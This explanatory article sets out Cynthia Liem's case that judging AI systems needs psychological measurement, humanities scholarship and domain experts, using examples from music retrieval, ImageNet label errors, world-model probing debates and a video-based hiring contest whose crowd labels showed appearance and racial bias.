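# Cynthia Liem on why trustworthy AI needs psychology, the humanities and domain experts

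## What Liem argues and the work it comes from

Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good grounds to rely on, because it does what it should without causing undue harm. Much of the work on it is engineering, such as building better models, cleaning data and making tests stricter. Cynthia Liem, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, argues that engineering alone cannot make AI trustworthy. She thinks psychologists, humanities scholars, professionals in the field where a system is used and the people it affects should also help judge whether it measures the right thing and for whom it works. Psychology, the other social sciences and the humanities together make up the human sciences, which study people and what they make.

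Liem trained as a computer scientist and a classical pianist at the same time, taking master's degrees at Delft and at the Royal Conservatoire in The Hague. She then took a doctorate in music information retrieval, the field that finds and organises music by computer. In *Reducing blind spots*, a July 2025 interview on ict-research.nl, she says she chose it because she knew the problems of the classical music world from inside and had the technical means to work on them. A Google scholarship paid for the doctorate and led to internships at the company. She found that industry had the infrastructure to open up information but few incentives to look at blind spots, so she stayed at a university. A TU Eindhoven lecture biography describes her later move to "broader public-interest domains", which have included libraries, hiring and public services. PublicSpaces (2026), introducing her as a conference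 speaker, mentions her work with investigative journalists, including those covering the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Liem makes three main claims. The first is that measuring people requires the sciences that study people, because nobody can read personality or suitability for a job off an instrument, as they can temperature. The second is that domain experts (people with professional knowledge of the field, such as recruiters or librarians) and the people affected should help decide what counts as a good result. The third is that if engineers have set a system to predict the wrong thing, a more accurate model won't fix the mistake.

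Liem's recent public remarks are less blunt than that. She names neither psychology nor the humanities in the 2025 interview, and the claim about psychology rests mainly on her research on hiring. Her closest remark about targets is a question about machine learning tools, "What is it that the system is optimizing". She also asks whether the pattern a system has found is meaningful and which counterexamples to test it with. In October 2026 the Dutch outlet Netkwesties reported on Liem as a speaker under a headline quotation that translates as "AI is subjective and the past determines the future", with a warning to stay alert to both. The headline survives in an aggregator's notice of the report, Drimble's *AI is subjectief en het verleden bepaalt de toekomst* (2026). It gives no argument for the claim, but the way machine learning works does support one.

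### Inputs, labels and what the score leaves out

In supervised machine learning, engineers start from examples that each pair an input x, say a recording, with a label y, say "happy" or "sad", that somebody has attached to it. A training algorithm searches for the function f with the lowest average of L(f(x), y) over the training set, where L is a penalty that grows as the output f(x) gets further from the label y. Engineers then score f on a test set of examples held back from training. A high test score means that f has learned a pattern that also holds for new recordings.

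Engineers train a system to reproduce a set of labels, then score it against them. The field calls these labels ground truth, but people chose the categories and assigned them before the system existed. Liem's headline can fairly be read to mean that the labels contain people's judgements, and that the system applies those old judgements to new cases.

The label y is used in both training and testing. Suppose users care instead about how a piece actually strikes listeners, and call this z. Neither the training penalty nor the test score includes z. For example, suppose annotators marked a hundred major-key pieces as happy, but listeners would hear twenty of them as sad. A model that reproduces every label would score 100% on these pieces and misjudge twenty. Making f better at predicting y would neither reveal nor fix the problem.

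The claim has a limit, because a good model can average out annotators' random slips and end up more accurate than its own labels. But it will learn errors that follow a pattern, such as a habit of treating major keys as cheerful.

Psychologists have worked on the gap between y and z for decades and have a vocabulary for it. A construct is a property, such as personality or intelligence, that researchers have to infer because they can't observe it directly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which contains a primer on psychological measurement for machine learning researchers, gives the example of work engagement, which one questionnaire assesses through groups of questions on vigour, dedication and absorption. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across items, raters or occasions. One way to check it is to give the same test twice. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow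 for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds the check of rewording the same question. Validity is how far evidence and theory support interpreting a measurement as a measure of the intended construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies that idea to the tests developers use to compare language models.

Reliability does not guarantee validity. Five annotators who call every major-key piece happy agree perfectly, and they may all be wrong.

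### Three problems from classical music

Liem gave the example of the cheerful major key to ict-research.nl, along with two others. The fault is in a different place in each.

Liem points out that most music services suit pop, where an artist, a title and an album are enough to describe a song. Classical performers typically play works in several movements that a composer wrote earlier. If Beethoven is listed as the artist, there is no field for the pianist, and if the pianist is listed, Beethoven's name has to go in the title. The problem comes from the database's columns, which somebody chose before any learning began, rather than from a model's wrong prediction.

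Pop listeners tend to regard recordings of the same piece by different performers as near-duplicates, so one can stand for all. For someone studying the work professionally, the differences matter, and it helps to know every recording that exists. Whether software should group the recordings therefore depends on who is searching. In her doctoral thesis, *Multifaceted Approaches to Music Information Retrieval*, Liem (2015) took the musician's perspective. She compared many recordings of the same piece and used the differences in timing to show where performers have more or less artistic freedom. Dutch doctoral candidates also defend a list of short propositions. In one of hers, Liem calls ambiguity of interpretation "an asset for search engine scenarios", where others would factor it out. In another, which does not mention music, she argues that if key performance indicators measure success,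 "mediocre performance will be the default standard". This is close to her claim about badly chosen targets in the interview ten years later.

Liem says a piece in a major key isn't necessarily happy, but many automatic classifiers learn from faulty annotations that suggest it is.

These illustrations come from a musician's experience and don't show how often music services get things wrong. An engineer can add a composer field in an afternoon, but has to learn from somebody that it is missing.

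### Listeners, sound engineers and musicologists

Liem, Müller and colleagues (2011) had already made a broader case in *The need for music information retrieval with user-centered and multimodal strategies*, arguing that researchers who equate music with its audio signal leave out much of what people respond to. The paper, which Liem reprinted as the first chapter of the thesis, draws on experiments by other groups. In several of these, researchers sorted songs into genres using features (quantities computed from the raw data and given to a model) from speech recognition. They had chosen these features because they worked well on speech, not for any musical reason, and performance stopped improving. Recommendation systems that relied on the behaviour of other listeners matched or beat those that analysed the sound.

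People also searched for music using cultural information that the audio doesn't contain. One person wanted to identify a "spooky tune" heard at Halloween and used in cartoons to signal that someone had died. Liem and colleagues concluded that an objective ground truth for music is "often nonexistent". In their view, the best substitute comes from observation and some agreement among several people.

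Their evidence is mixed. Adding rhythm to the features improved genre classification, so the performance ceiling was partly due to inadequate engineering.

A year later, Liem, Rauber and colleagues examined why professionals so rarely adopted the technology that researchers built for them. *Music Information Technology and Professional Stakeholder Audiences* collects experiences from sound engineers, performers, musicologists and the music industry. Two of its eight authors had built systems discussed in the paper. Joshua Reiss had worked on software that mixes a band's sound with little or no human help. When New Scientist covered it, established record producers were hostile, with comments like "Is this a joke?", but musicians and hobbyists were not. Christopher Raphael had tried out an accompaniment program, which plays the orchestral part and adjusts to a live soloist, with over a hundred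 soloists at Indiana University. Most who gave an opinion were very positive, but only a few students accepted a copy to use at home. One composer objected that the program prioritized following the soloist over every other musical consideration, and so distorted the timing of the piano part for no apparent purpose.

The groups also judged success differently. Researchers reported precision (the share of retrieved items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the system retrieves), but these figures often failed to convince people outside engineering. Performers cared about ease of use and natural interaction. For software that tracks a live performance in a score, speed mattered more than getting every note right. Companies had little use for a high-scoring technology that did not fit their business model.

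Musicologists had a more basic objection. Music retrieval researchers were training systems to recognise genres such as "country", "soul" and "classical", but most musicologists would call these styles. To them, a genre is a type of composition, such as the symphony or the string quartet. They would also say the list leaves out many styles, and some reject sorting music this way at all. Hardly any musicologists had adopted the tools. In 64 volumes of a leading musicology journal, Liem and colleagues found only eleven articles, besides some reviews, that even touched on computing.

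This is suggestive but informal support for giving domain experts a say, because it rests on collected experiences and not on a controlled comparison. A sound engineer who fears losing their job may also reject a mixing program that works well, so professional dislike is weak evidence of a bad target. The quarrel over genre is stronger evidence, because there the experts dispute the labels themselves.

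### The same words in different professions

"Genre" is also a small example of a problem Liem stressed in 2025. She told ict-research.nl that when computer scientists talk about data, models, predictions or outcomes, the words have "a vastly different meaning" for colleagues in other sectors. She sees helping to bridge that gap as one use of her own background.

She did not spell out the differences, but these are some examples. In machine learning, a prediction is any output f(x), so a program that labels a 1965 recording as soul has "predicted" its genre without forecasting anything. An official who hears that a system predicts fraud may think it forecasts what a particular person will do, or even that it has established that the person committed fraud. Computer scientists usually use "model" to mean a fitted function, which they judge by its accuracy on a test set. A psychologist may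 mean a theory of how a trait leads to behaviour, and will want to know why the theory should hold. "Outcome" can refer to a column in a dataset or to what happens to someone's income.

Mix-ups like these affect the choice of target. For example, a recruiter asks for the best candidates, and the engineer builds a system that finds the candidates most similar to those with high labels. Both can be satisfied without noticing the difference.

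### How much evidence there is for the humanities

The humanities part of Liem's view has little direct support, nearly all of it from music. In the introduction to her thesis, Liem notes that the humanities and social sciences studied music long before computer scientists did, and calls bringing in their insights "of essential importance". She was writing about music technology, not AI in general. She acted on this to some extent in her prototype for choosing soundtracks for home videos, which builds on musicology, media studies and music psychology. Users describe the story the video should tell before the prototype suggests any music. Even so, she classed the thesis as multidisciplinary, the most modest of the labels she considered. It borrowed ideas from other fields but remained a work of computer science.

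The most direct evidence is in the paper on professional users, where musicologists challenge the use of labels as ground truth. This is evidence of disagreement, but there is no case in the paper where humanities scholars helped redesign a system and people then had better grounds to rely on it.

It also gives a reason to expect such cases to be hard to produce. Liem and colleagues write that reproducibility, which engineers prize, plays no part in contemporary music analysis. Schenkerian analysis, a well-known method for studying the structure of tonal music, is supposed to give a result unique to the analyst. Scholars who work this way can tell an engineer that a set of labels is naive, but they will seldom supply a better set to train on.

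When the two fields did meet, computing could help the humanities. The musicologist Nicholas Cook used computer analysis of tempo and dynamics in some seventy years of recordings of a few Chopin mazurkas to trace which performers had influenced which. Consistent measurement was vital to the study, and Liem and colleagues doubt that anyone would have attempted it by ear.

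## Why psychological measurement matters for testing machine learning

Psychologists are better placed than musicologists to improve on a set of labels, because much of their work is building and checking measures. In *Psychology Meets Machine Learning*, Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018) set out what machine learning researchers could learn from psychologists. The chapter grew out of discussions between computer scientists and psychologists about screening job candidates. The argument belongs to all seven authors, who come from both fields.

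### What each field checks

Psychology and machine learning both predict some y from some x using a function f(x). In the chapter's example, a psychologist and a machine learning researcher each want to predict how a personnel adviser will rate a candidate. The psychologist gives candidates an IQ test and a personality questionnaire, fits a linear regression, and reports that conscientiousness predicts the rating but neuroticism does not. The machine learning researcher collects portrait photographs, reduces the pixels of each to 128 numbers, trains a neural network on them, and reports an average error of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for linear regression.

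The psychologist had a theoretical reason for every number in the input x and checked the instruments that produced it, but probably never tried a different function f. The machine learning researcher compared several functions, but may not know why the brightness of a photograph should bear on someone's fitness for a job. Liem and colleagues add that machine learning researchers hardly ever question whether the output y matches what they want to measure. Psychologists get this wrong too, and many of their findings have failed to replicate, but they do treat it as an open question.

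The habit of trusting y began with problems where it makes sense. If y is a handwritten digit or the outline of an object, a person can check it by looking. Nobody can check conscientiousness that way, and the algorithm can't detect this problem because it processes all data, from petal lengths to credit scores, simply as numbers.

### Labels that agree and are still wrong

Researchers who pay crowds to label data usually check that the labellers agree, or that a clear majority chose one answer. Liem and colleagues point out that these checks measure reliability, not validity.

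Suppose two people rate the conscientiousness of five employees from photographs, and both go by how neatly each person dresses. (The numbers are invented.)

| Employee | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average label | Deadlines met out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Most annotation teams would be pleased with that, but the correlation between the average label and deadlines met is exactly 0. Hiring ten more raters who also judge by clothes would make the labels more reliable, but no more useful for finding people who meet deadlines.

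Reliability still matters, because random error makes real relationships look weaker. If the true correlation between conscientiousness and meeting deadlines is 0.5, a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.64 will show a correlation of only 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4, even if the record of deadlines is perfect. The right check for reliability also depends on the construct. Personality scores should be much the same a month later, but mood scores that never changed would be suspect.

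The labels in the table lack criterion validity, which is how well a score correlates with an outcome of interest. Psychologists call it predictive validity when they measure the outcome later. For instance, an airline might test applicants in a flight simulator and later compare the scores with how well the pilots it hired fly.

Construct validity is the evidence that the construct exists and that the score behaves as theory predicts. A measure of extraversion should correlate with other measures of extraversion (convergent validity) and much less with conscientiousness (divergent validity). Researchers built the case for the "Big Five" personality traits partly by finding similar dimensions in different cultures. Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is meant to measure, so a personality test with no questions about agreeableness falls short however well its other questions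 work.

Validity is a property of how people interpret the numbers, not of the numbers themselves. The labels above may be a valid measure of neat dress, but it is a mistake to read them as a measure of conscientiousness.

### Four ways to combine the fields

Liem and colleagues describe four ways of putting machine learning into psychological work and estimate how much resistance each would meet.

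They expect the least from replacing linear regression with a better statistical model. The questionnaires and the outcome stay the same, so psychologists give up nothing they care about.

Engineers could also keep their usual pipeline but choose features for psychological reasons. People could then understand what goes into the model. Many engineers regard hand-made features as old-fashioned, though, and models that learn their own features are often more accurate.

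A more ambitious plan is to replace a test with a trained model, which might take a video and predict the Big Five scores that a questionnaire would have given. Psychologists would recognise these scores, but the model might base them on some pattern in the data other than personality, so the chapter calls for "extreme care" and extensive validation.

The most controversial option is end-to-end learning, where a model predicts the final rating directly from raw video, with no interpretable variables in between. Liem and colleagues doubt that psychologists would find such a mapping meaningful or that it could lead to real collaboration.

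This ranking is the judgement of seven people who had worked together, not the result of a survey. It is also in some tension with the chapter's view of the flight simulator. The chapter accepts that a test of that kind needs no theory of the underlying traits, provided it predicts later performance. The same argument could justify using an end-to-end model that predicted later performance equally well. In practice, though, engineers more often have somebody's ratings than years of performance records, and predictive accuracy doesn't explain to applicants why they were rejected.

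Large pretrained models, which learn from huge amounts of text before anyone adapts them to a task, have since blurred the categories. A recruiter can ask one language model to count an applicant's examples of teamwork, to estimate Big Five scores from a transcript, or to say whether to invite the person. The count is a feature, the estimate replaces a personality test, and the recommendation is close to end-to-end. The chapter also looks too pessimistic about whether psychologists would work on opaque models. The validity-guided workflow for language models in psychology is one sign that they are doing so. The chapter's reason for caution has held up better. Pretrained models became dominant because they are capable and convenient, and neither quality shows that a personality score from one measures personality.

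### Laptops, notebooks and a bucket

In software testing, an oracle specifies the correct output. Labels play that role in supervised learning, and in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) wanted to test the labels instead of the model. They looked for faults in ImageNet, a vast collection of labelled photographs that helped make deep learning successful. Its labels name ordinary visible objects, so one might hope they are reliable.

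They ran four well-known image classifiers (VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and ResNet101) on 50,000 images from the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which every image has one of a thousand labels. Each classifier included the official label in its top five guesses more than 90% of the time, but for 2,269 images (4.5%), none of them did. They reasoned that if several good models miss in the same way, the label may be at fault.

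To sort these cases they used two heuristics. One was entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its confidence:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. H is 0 if all the confidence is on one class, 1 if it is split evenly between two, and almost 10 if it is spread evenly over all thousand classes. High entropy in every model suggests that the image shows nothing clear. For example, the standard cropping of one image labelled "kneepad" had removed everything except a white patch. When the models agree on a class other than the label and entropy is low, this suggests that something else in the image is more prominent than the labelled object. For example, all four models classified a picture labelled "bucket" as a baseball with complete confidence.

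The other heuristic used WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. Liem and Panichella looked up the class names and found 11 pairs of synonyms, six pairs with the same name but different meanings, and two pairs where one thing is part of the other. One pair of synonyms was "laptop" and "notebook", which ImageNet treats as separate classes. The most common confusion was answering "notebook" for a "laptop" image, which happened 114 times out of a possible 200 (50 images for each of four models). A model could only do better on these images by learning the arbitrary reasons they were labelled with one word rather than the other.

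A psychologist would say that the two classes lack divergent validity. ImageNet also has a content problem, because more than 100 of its thousand classes are kinds of dog. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general visual ability than it seems.

Liem and Panichella present their method as a way to decide where people should look first, and the 4.5% is not an error rate for ImageNet. The models will be wrong about some of those images, since they all learned from the same data and may make the same mistakes. The WordNet search also needs checking, because it lists "harp" and "harmonica" as synonyms.

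### A map in an untrained network

Researchers can also misread what they find inside a model. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), gave the language model Llama-2 the names of places and recorded its activations, the numbers its layers compute along the way. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple function from activations to some outside variable, in this case latitude and longitude. If Z holds the activations and C the true coordinates, the probe is the matrix W that minimises

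‖C − ZW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the λ term discourages extreme weights. The probe also worked for places it had not seen. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "basic ingredients" of a fuller world model, and on social media Tegmark declared that language models were more than "stochastic parrots".

In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) replied by finding similar patterns in models nobody would call intelligent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can handle many kinds of task as people do. Altmeyer ran the experiments, and Liem supervised and contributed to the concept, method and literature review.

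Their first model was an untrained neural network with random weights. They gave it data on 4,217 places, including noisy coordinates mixed in with 490 columns of random numbers. A probe on its 400 hidden units still recovered a rough world map. Next they took interest rates on US government bonds and applied principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many columns in a few. The first two components closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists watch for signs of recession. A small network trained to predict economic growth from the same rates also contained both quantities.

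The last model, FOMC-RoBERTa, was closer to Llama-2. Other researchers had trained it to classify statements by the US central bank as "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" or neutral. Probes on its activations could predict inflation about as well as a simple forecast from past values. Altmeyer and colleagues then fed it sentences about birds, including one about bringing the number of doves back to target to avoid "dovelation". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing bird numbers and lower inflation for sentences about shrinking ones, though the effect was weaker than for sentences about prices.

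This is funny and makes the point, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. There were only ten sentences of each kind. Altmeyer and colleagues wrote five and picked the other five from ChatGPT's suggestions after sorting them by the probe's predictions. The result shows that the probe can be fooled, but not how often. The fault may also lie in the probe, since the model could distinguish doves from prices in a way the probe does not detect.

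### Why a correlation is not enough

Their main argument doesn't depend on the birds. A finding supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose probes would find a map in 95% of generally intelligent models and in 90% of models that had only learned statistics about words. Finding a map would then multiply the odds of general intelligence by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which is very weak evidence. Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to treat general intelligence as the hypothesis that needs proof, and to test it against the more ordinary possibility that the model reflects patterns in its data.

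They also use social science to explain why people skip this step. In a 1944 experiment, people who watched simple shapes move described them as characters in a story. Later theory holds that people explain unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves, and do so more when they are lonely or need to feel competent with something they don't understand. AI researchers are under heavy pressure to look competent. Confirmation bias also contributes, because a researcher who hopes to find intelligence may never ask what a model without intelligence would have done.

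For *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and becoming more so. This offers some support, but explaining why people might believe something does not make it false, and none of this shows that Gurnee and Tegmark were fooling themselves.

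### Replies and better controls

In *Spurious Sparks of AGI*, the blog post that led to the paper, Altmeyer calls probing useful and the maps interesting, but objects to overstated claims about what the results mean.

The untrained network is the weakest of the examples, because its inputs already contained the coordinates. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose a rule that excludes it. Under this rule, a network has learned a world model only if an equally simple probe could not have read that model directly from the input. Llama-2's map might fail the rule too. Llama-2 received names rather than coordinates, which makes the comparison with the untrained network seem unfair, but Li and colleagues note that simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough geography.

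Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the control needed in this dispute. It used static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context, based on the words that appear near it in text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists of places and historical figures, then fitted the same kind of probe. The averaged vectors explained 50–59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with 88–91% for the Llama-2 models. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish places with the same name, explained 79%.

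Llama-2 was still clearly better, with a typical error of about 760 km against 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. Much of the advantage came from putting places in the right country, which richer word associations could also explain. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding cannot show whether language models have world models, and does not claim that they lack them. This supports Altmeyer and colleagues on what can be inferred from decoding, using a much fairer comparison than theirs.

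A model may still use a map that comes from word statistics. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the geometry of time and place in simple word-embedding models to correlations in text, and finds the same patterns in larger models. It also says that models use this geometry in their computations. To test that, researchers have to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark did some of this with individual neurons, and the 2024 examples don't weaken that evidence.

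Random networks have since become a more common control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into parts that people can label. In many settings, standard quality scores were similar for trained and random models. Other measures do separate them. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for these tools, probes were right 94% of the time on a trained model and 84% on a random one, a comparison that makes the 94% much more informative.

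### What a better score would have to show

The 2024 paper is about inference and is a poor guide to what AI can do. It played down AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for solving geometry problems, partly because logic programs had been proving theorems in Euclidean geometry since the 1950s. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, some of them famous, and the comparison with earlier programs can't account for those results. A new proof is also far better evidence of ability than a map inside a model, because the model couldn't have copied the proof from its training data.

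In *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept that language models have correctly solved open problems but deny that this shows general intelligence. Their disagreement with people who say AGI has arrived is largely about validity, specifically which abilities count as general intelligence and whether the tests sample enough of them.

Researchers now ask the same about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies psychologists' types of validity to them. For a test of "reasoning", it recommends checking that the tasks cover the important kinds of reasoning, and that scores correlate with those on similar tests but not with those on unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to measure this validity. It compares a new statistical model of capabilities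 with factor analysis, the technique psychologists used to find the main dimensions of personality.

Borrowing psychologists' methods is safer than borrowing their tests. Ibrahim and Cheng question the assumption that researchers should evaluate language models on benchmarks designed for people. A questionnaire may predict how people behave at work because of things people share, such as memory and fatigue. Researchers would have to collect new evidence to find out whether it predicts anything about a language model.

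## Hiring as a test case: predicting interview invitations from video

In 2017 Liem and a master's student, Achmadnoer Sukma Wicaksana, built a hiring system meant to make sense to psychologists and recruiters. They built it for a contest run by ChaLearn, which organises machine learning challenges. Teams had to predict from short videos whom people would invite to a job interview, then explain the predictions in words.

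The chapter on psychology and machine learning uses this system as its worked example. Liem and Sukma Wicaksana also co-wrote the organisers' account of the contest, *Explaining First Impressions* by Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018). Some of the sharpest criticism of the data therefore comes from people who entered the contest.

### How the clips got their scores

The organisers cut 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds from roughly 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Teams trained their systems on 6,000 clips and tuned them on 2,000. The organisers kept the labels of the last 2,000 secret for the final test.

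Nobody in the clips was applying for a job, so the organisers paid about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to act as human resources specialists whose candidates had already passed a check on competence. Each worker watched two clips and answered one question for each Big Five trait, choosing who seemed more friendly, authentic, organised, comfortable and imaginative. Finally, they chose whom they would rather interview.

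Liem and colleagues report 321,684 pairs. Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) released the raw answers with *Person Perception Biases Exposed*. These answers cover about 345,000 pairs, of which 323,178 have a usable answer to the interview question.

A statistical model, known as Bradley-Terry-Luce, turned the choices into scores. It gives each clip i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(a worker prefers i to j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

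Two clips of equal strength each win half the time, and a clip that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The organisers found the strengths that made the workers' choices most likely, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. This let them compare clips that no worker had seen together.

The scores matched more than 65% of the workers' choices, while random guessing would match 50%. Only one worker judged each pair, so the organisers couldn't check agreement between workers directly. They later had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs. These people agreed more than chance would predict, but far from completely. Average entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, ranged from 0.72 for "organised" to 0.85 for "imaginative".

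### What an accuracy of 0.8950 means

The contest measured accuracy as 1 minus the mean absolute error:

A = 1 − (1/N) Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the predicted score for clip i, gᵢ is the score from the crowd, and N is the number of clips. If a system predicts 0.6 for a clip that the crowd scored 0.5, the error is 0.1.

Liem and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.8950 on interview scores for an improved version of their system and 0.9198 for the winning team. The average errors are therefore 0.1050 and 0.0802, a difference the chapter calls small in absolute terms. But most of the crowd's scores lie close to the middle, so a small error is easy to achieve. Escalante and colleagues found that always guessing the average would give an accuracy of 0.8817.

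| Method | Accuracy | Average error | Error removed, compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the average | 0.8817 | 0.1183 | 0% |
| Sukma Wicaksana and Liem, contest entry | 0.8877 | 0.1123 | 5% |
| Sukma Wicaksana and Liem, improved version | 0.8950 | 0.1050 | 11% |
| Winning team, tuning clips | 0.9198 | 0.0802 | 32% |
| Winning team, final test | 0.9209 | 0.0791 | 33% |

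By this measure the winner improved on guessing about three times as much as the interpretable system did, so interpretability reduced accuracy more than the raw scores suggest. The formula that Escalante and colleagues print divides a system's error by the error from guessing the average. It would have made the gap obvious, giving the improved version about 0.11 and the winner 0.33, but the scores they report fit the simpler formula.

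The fourth-ranked team scored 0.8721, worse than guessing. One reason to distrust small errors on this dataset, according to *Enhancing Apparent Personality Trait Analysis with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (2024), is that training tends to push predictions towards the average. Such predictions keep the error small but are little use for finding the best candidates.

Escalante and colleagues also tested whether systems could predict if a clip was above or below average. The best was right 77.1% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. A system that used a single still frame and no sound was right 71.2% of the time, which suggests that the crowd's choices depended a lot on how people looked.

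All these scores may overstate how well the systems would do on people they have never seen. For 84% of the test clips, the training set contained another clip from the same video, so a system could partly learn to recognise the person or the room. The organisers reply that pose and scene can change a lot within a video. *Background Hardly Matters* (2019), which puts the figure at 83%, treats the overlap as a flaw in the test. Researchers have kept using the same split, as in *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025).

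### A system recruiters could read

Sukma Wicaksana and Liem chose features they could describe in ordinary language. Software measured how often and how strongly 18 facial movements appeared, such as a raised cheek or a wrinkled nose. It then combined these movements into seven emotions. For example, raised cheeks and lifted lip corners counted as happiness. Other features described the overall movement of the face, the pitch and energy of the voice, and the number of words spoken.

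They also applied eight readability formulas to the transcripts. Intelligence tests are among the better predictors of job performance, but nobody had tested the people in the videos, so they used difficult words as an indirect clue to intelligence. Psychology informed this guess, but neither Sukma Wicaksana nor Liem had shown that the formulas, which other researchers designed for written text, measure intelligence in 15 seconds of speech.

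The system had about a hundred features in six groups, while the winner used thousands, many of them learned by neural networks. For each group, a linear regression made a prediction from a weighted sum of the features, and another regression combined the six predictions. Because several features measured nearly the same thing, the weights of individual features could be misleading. In the thesis behind the system, *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction* (2017), Sukma Wicaksana compared three standard ways of handling this problem. Liem supervised the thesis, and Annemarie Hiemstra of Erasmus University Rotterdam, a co-author of the chapter, sat on the committee.

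The system's written report listed every feature with the candidate's value, the usual range and how the candidate compared with the 6,000 training clips. One candidate's report showed 47 spoken words, at the 62nd percentile, with a note that a higher count usually raised the score. Sukma Wicaksana and Liem included every feature so that recruiters could decide what to read.

A recruiter who sees that line can ask why talking more should make someone a better candidate. The answer isn't in the report, but if the system had gone straight from video to score, nothing would have prompted the recruiter to ask.

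A jury of experts in psychology, recruitment and computing rated the explanations from the two teams that finished the second stage. It declared a tie, but gave the contest winners a higher average mark, 3.56 out of 5 against 3.16 for the system designed to be interpretable. On whether the explanations helped people understand the model, the scores were 3.83 and 2.4. The jury saw only a small sample of clips and the earlier version of the system. Still, building a system from simple parts evidently doesn't guarantee that people will find its explanations clear.

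The winners produced short explanations, such as that a woman got an invitation because she seemed agreeable and emotionally stable. A simple decision tree derived this reason from predicted personality scores, so the explanation did not reveal how the neural networks had arrived at those scores. It may also have conveyed little more than that people liked her, because the same workers had answered the personality and interview questions on the same screen, and the personality scores accounted for 91% of the variation in the interview scores.

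### What the crowd was measuring

A psychologist would not accept friendliness as the whole of extraversion, so Liem and colleagues recommend testing whether more than one question per trait would give better measurements. The screen always put the favourable word on the left, as in "Friendly (vs. reserved)", so workers in a hurry could pick the person they preferred and give the same answer six times. After looking at the clips with the highest and lowest scores, Liem and colleagues wondered whether the crowd had really been rating "youthful attractiveness".

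Jacques Junior and colleagues later found evidence for this. They used one model to estimate how attractive people looked and another to estimate their age, then compared pairs of white people of the same sex. Workers tended to choose the more attractive person, especially when the gap was large and both were women. They generally favoured older men and younger women. The attractiveness model had learned from the ratings of 60 people aged 18 to 27, so its estimates are rough.

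They also found that turning choices into scores widened the gaps between groups. When a pair contained an African-American and a white person, workers chose to interview the white person 53.0% of the time. After the conversion, the white person had the higher score in 56.8% of these pairs and the African-American in 41.4%, with the rest tied. The wider gap is the one that matters for an employer who ranks people by score, although some widening is expected when a model averages out noisy choices, because someone who wins slightly more than half of their comparisons ends up with a higher score.

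Escalante and colleagues calculated how many people in each group scored above average on the interview question:

| Group | Share above average |
|---|---|
| Women | 56.0% |
| Men | 49.5% |
| Asian | 56.2% |
| White | 53.9% |
| African-American | 44.4% |

If an employer invited everyone who scored above average, African-Americans would get invitations at 79% of the Asian rate and 82% of the white rate. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a rate below 80% of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination. The 79% figure falls just below that threshold, although only 3% of the people in the dataset were Asian. The winning system's predictions also followed the crowd's preference for older men.

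The organisers asked for *apparent* personality and wanted to learn what lies behind people's snap judgements, including the biased ones. Crowd impressions are the right labels for that purpose. They are much weaker labels for hiring, yet Escalante and colleagues also present the contest as a realistic case of a recruiter who needs reasons for a machine's recommendation.

Liem and colleagues cite research in which other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings did. But the contest had no specific job, no applications and no record of anyone's work, so nobody could check whether a 15-second impression predicted job performance.

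Performance records would have their own problems, because employers often rely on supervisors' ratings. In the chapter's example, a supervisor gives better ratings to employees who chat about football, and an algorithm trained on those ratings learns to select football fans.

### Who needs an explanation

Psychologists think an explanation should cover which variables a system uses, whether theory supports them and how reliably they were measured. Computer scientists are usually more interested in why the algorithm learned the patterns it did.

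Applicants want the procedure to relate to the job and give them a chance to show what they can do. They also want somebody at the company to look at their application, and they want an explanation if they are rejected. Hiring managers want to save time and be objective without putting applicants off or getting sued. They also want to stay in control, and will resist a tool that seems likely to replace them.

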